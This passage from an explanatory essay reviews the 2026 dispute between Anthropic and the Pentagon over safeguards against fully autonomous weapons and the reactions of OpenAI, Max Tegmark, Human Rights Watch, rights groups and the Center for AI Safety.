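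The Pentagon's argument was about authority. Undersecretary Emil Michael called Amodei a liar and accused him of trying to control the US military personally. He wrote that the department would always obey the law but would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*. This does not answer the point about reliability, but it is a serious objection to letting a company decide, and Amodei himself accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) describes a $200 million contract and the wider question of whether developers must remove their own safeguards to sell to the Pentagon.

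More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed a deal to replace it, according to City News Service. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Human responsibility is a looser condition than having a human decide on each attack, and it is compatible with the Pentagon's directive, which permits autonomous weapons.

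Anthropic also had separate rules for weapons and for dangerous AI. The weapons exception was part of its military contracts, while its Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with catastrophic risks from AI itself. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) explains that the company had originally promised to stop training new models until it could guarantee certain safety measures in advance. On 24 February, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic published a version of the policy with less demanding commitments. The company thus held firm on weapons while relaxing its rules on catastrophic AI risks, though the timing does not show that the dispute caused the change.

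Tegmark gave a wider set of reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), published the day after Amodei's refusal. He called autonomous weapons an affront to dignity and said that current AI is brittle and unpredictable, and that even effective weapons could escalate a conflict and would spread to terrorists. He praised Anthropic and OpenAI but wanted a law, because he thought public safety should not depend on a company's internal policy. He also wrote that all AI should be under meaningful human control, especially AI that could kill. This was the closest anyone in the dispute came to connecting the two subjects, but the harms he described were those in the 2015 letter and did not include an AI seeking power for itself.

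From the Campaign's side, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treated the Pentagon's decision as a sign that it was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch urged CCW members, who were meeting in Geneva that week, to push back. Like Tegmark, it wanted governments to set the limits. It was concerned about how the Pentagon would use the weapons, whoever supplied the software.

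When Anthropic took the government to court, four other rights organisations filed a brief that supported neither side. They argued that Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons did not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI that the Pentagon already uses (Abolitionist Law Center, *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court*, 2026). Opinio Juris likewise called for more attention to AI that advises commanders, which has received less than autonomous weapons.

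The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, also covered the dispute. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported that fully autonomous AI weapons were not yet in use but that AI already carried out or assisted significant parts of military operations. It cited Project Maven, the program Google had abandoned, which now combines many sources of information for the Pentagon. Neither Anthropic's exception nor a treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would stop an army from relying on such a system as long as a person approved each strike.
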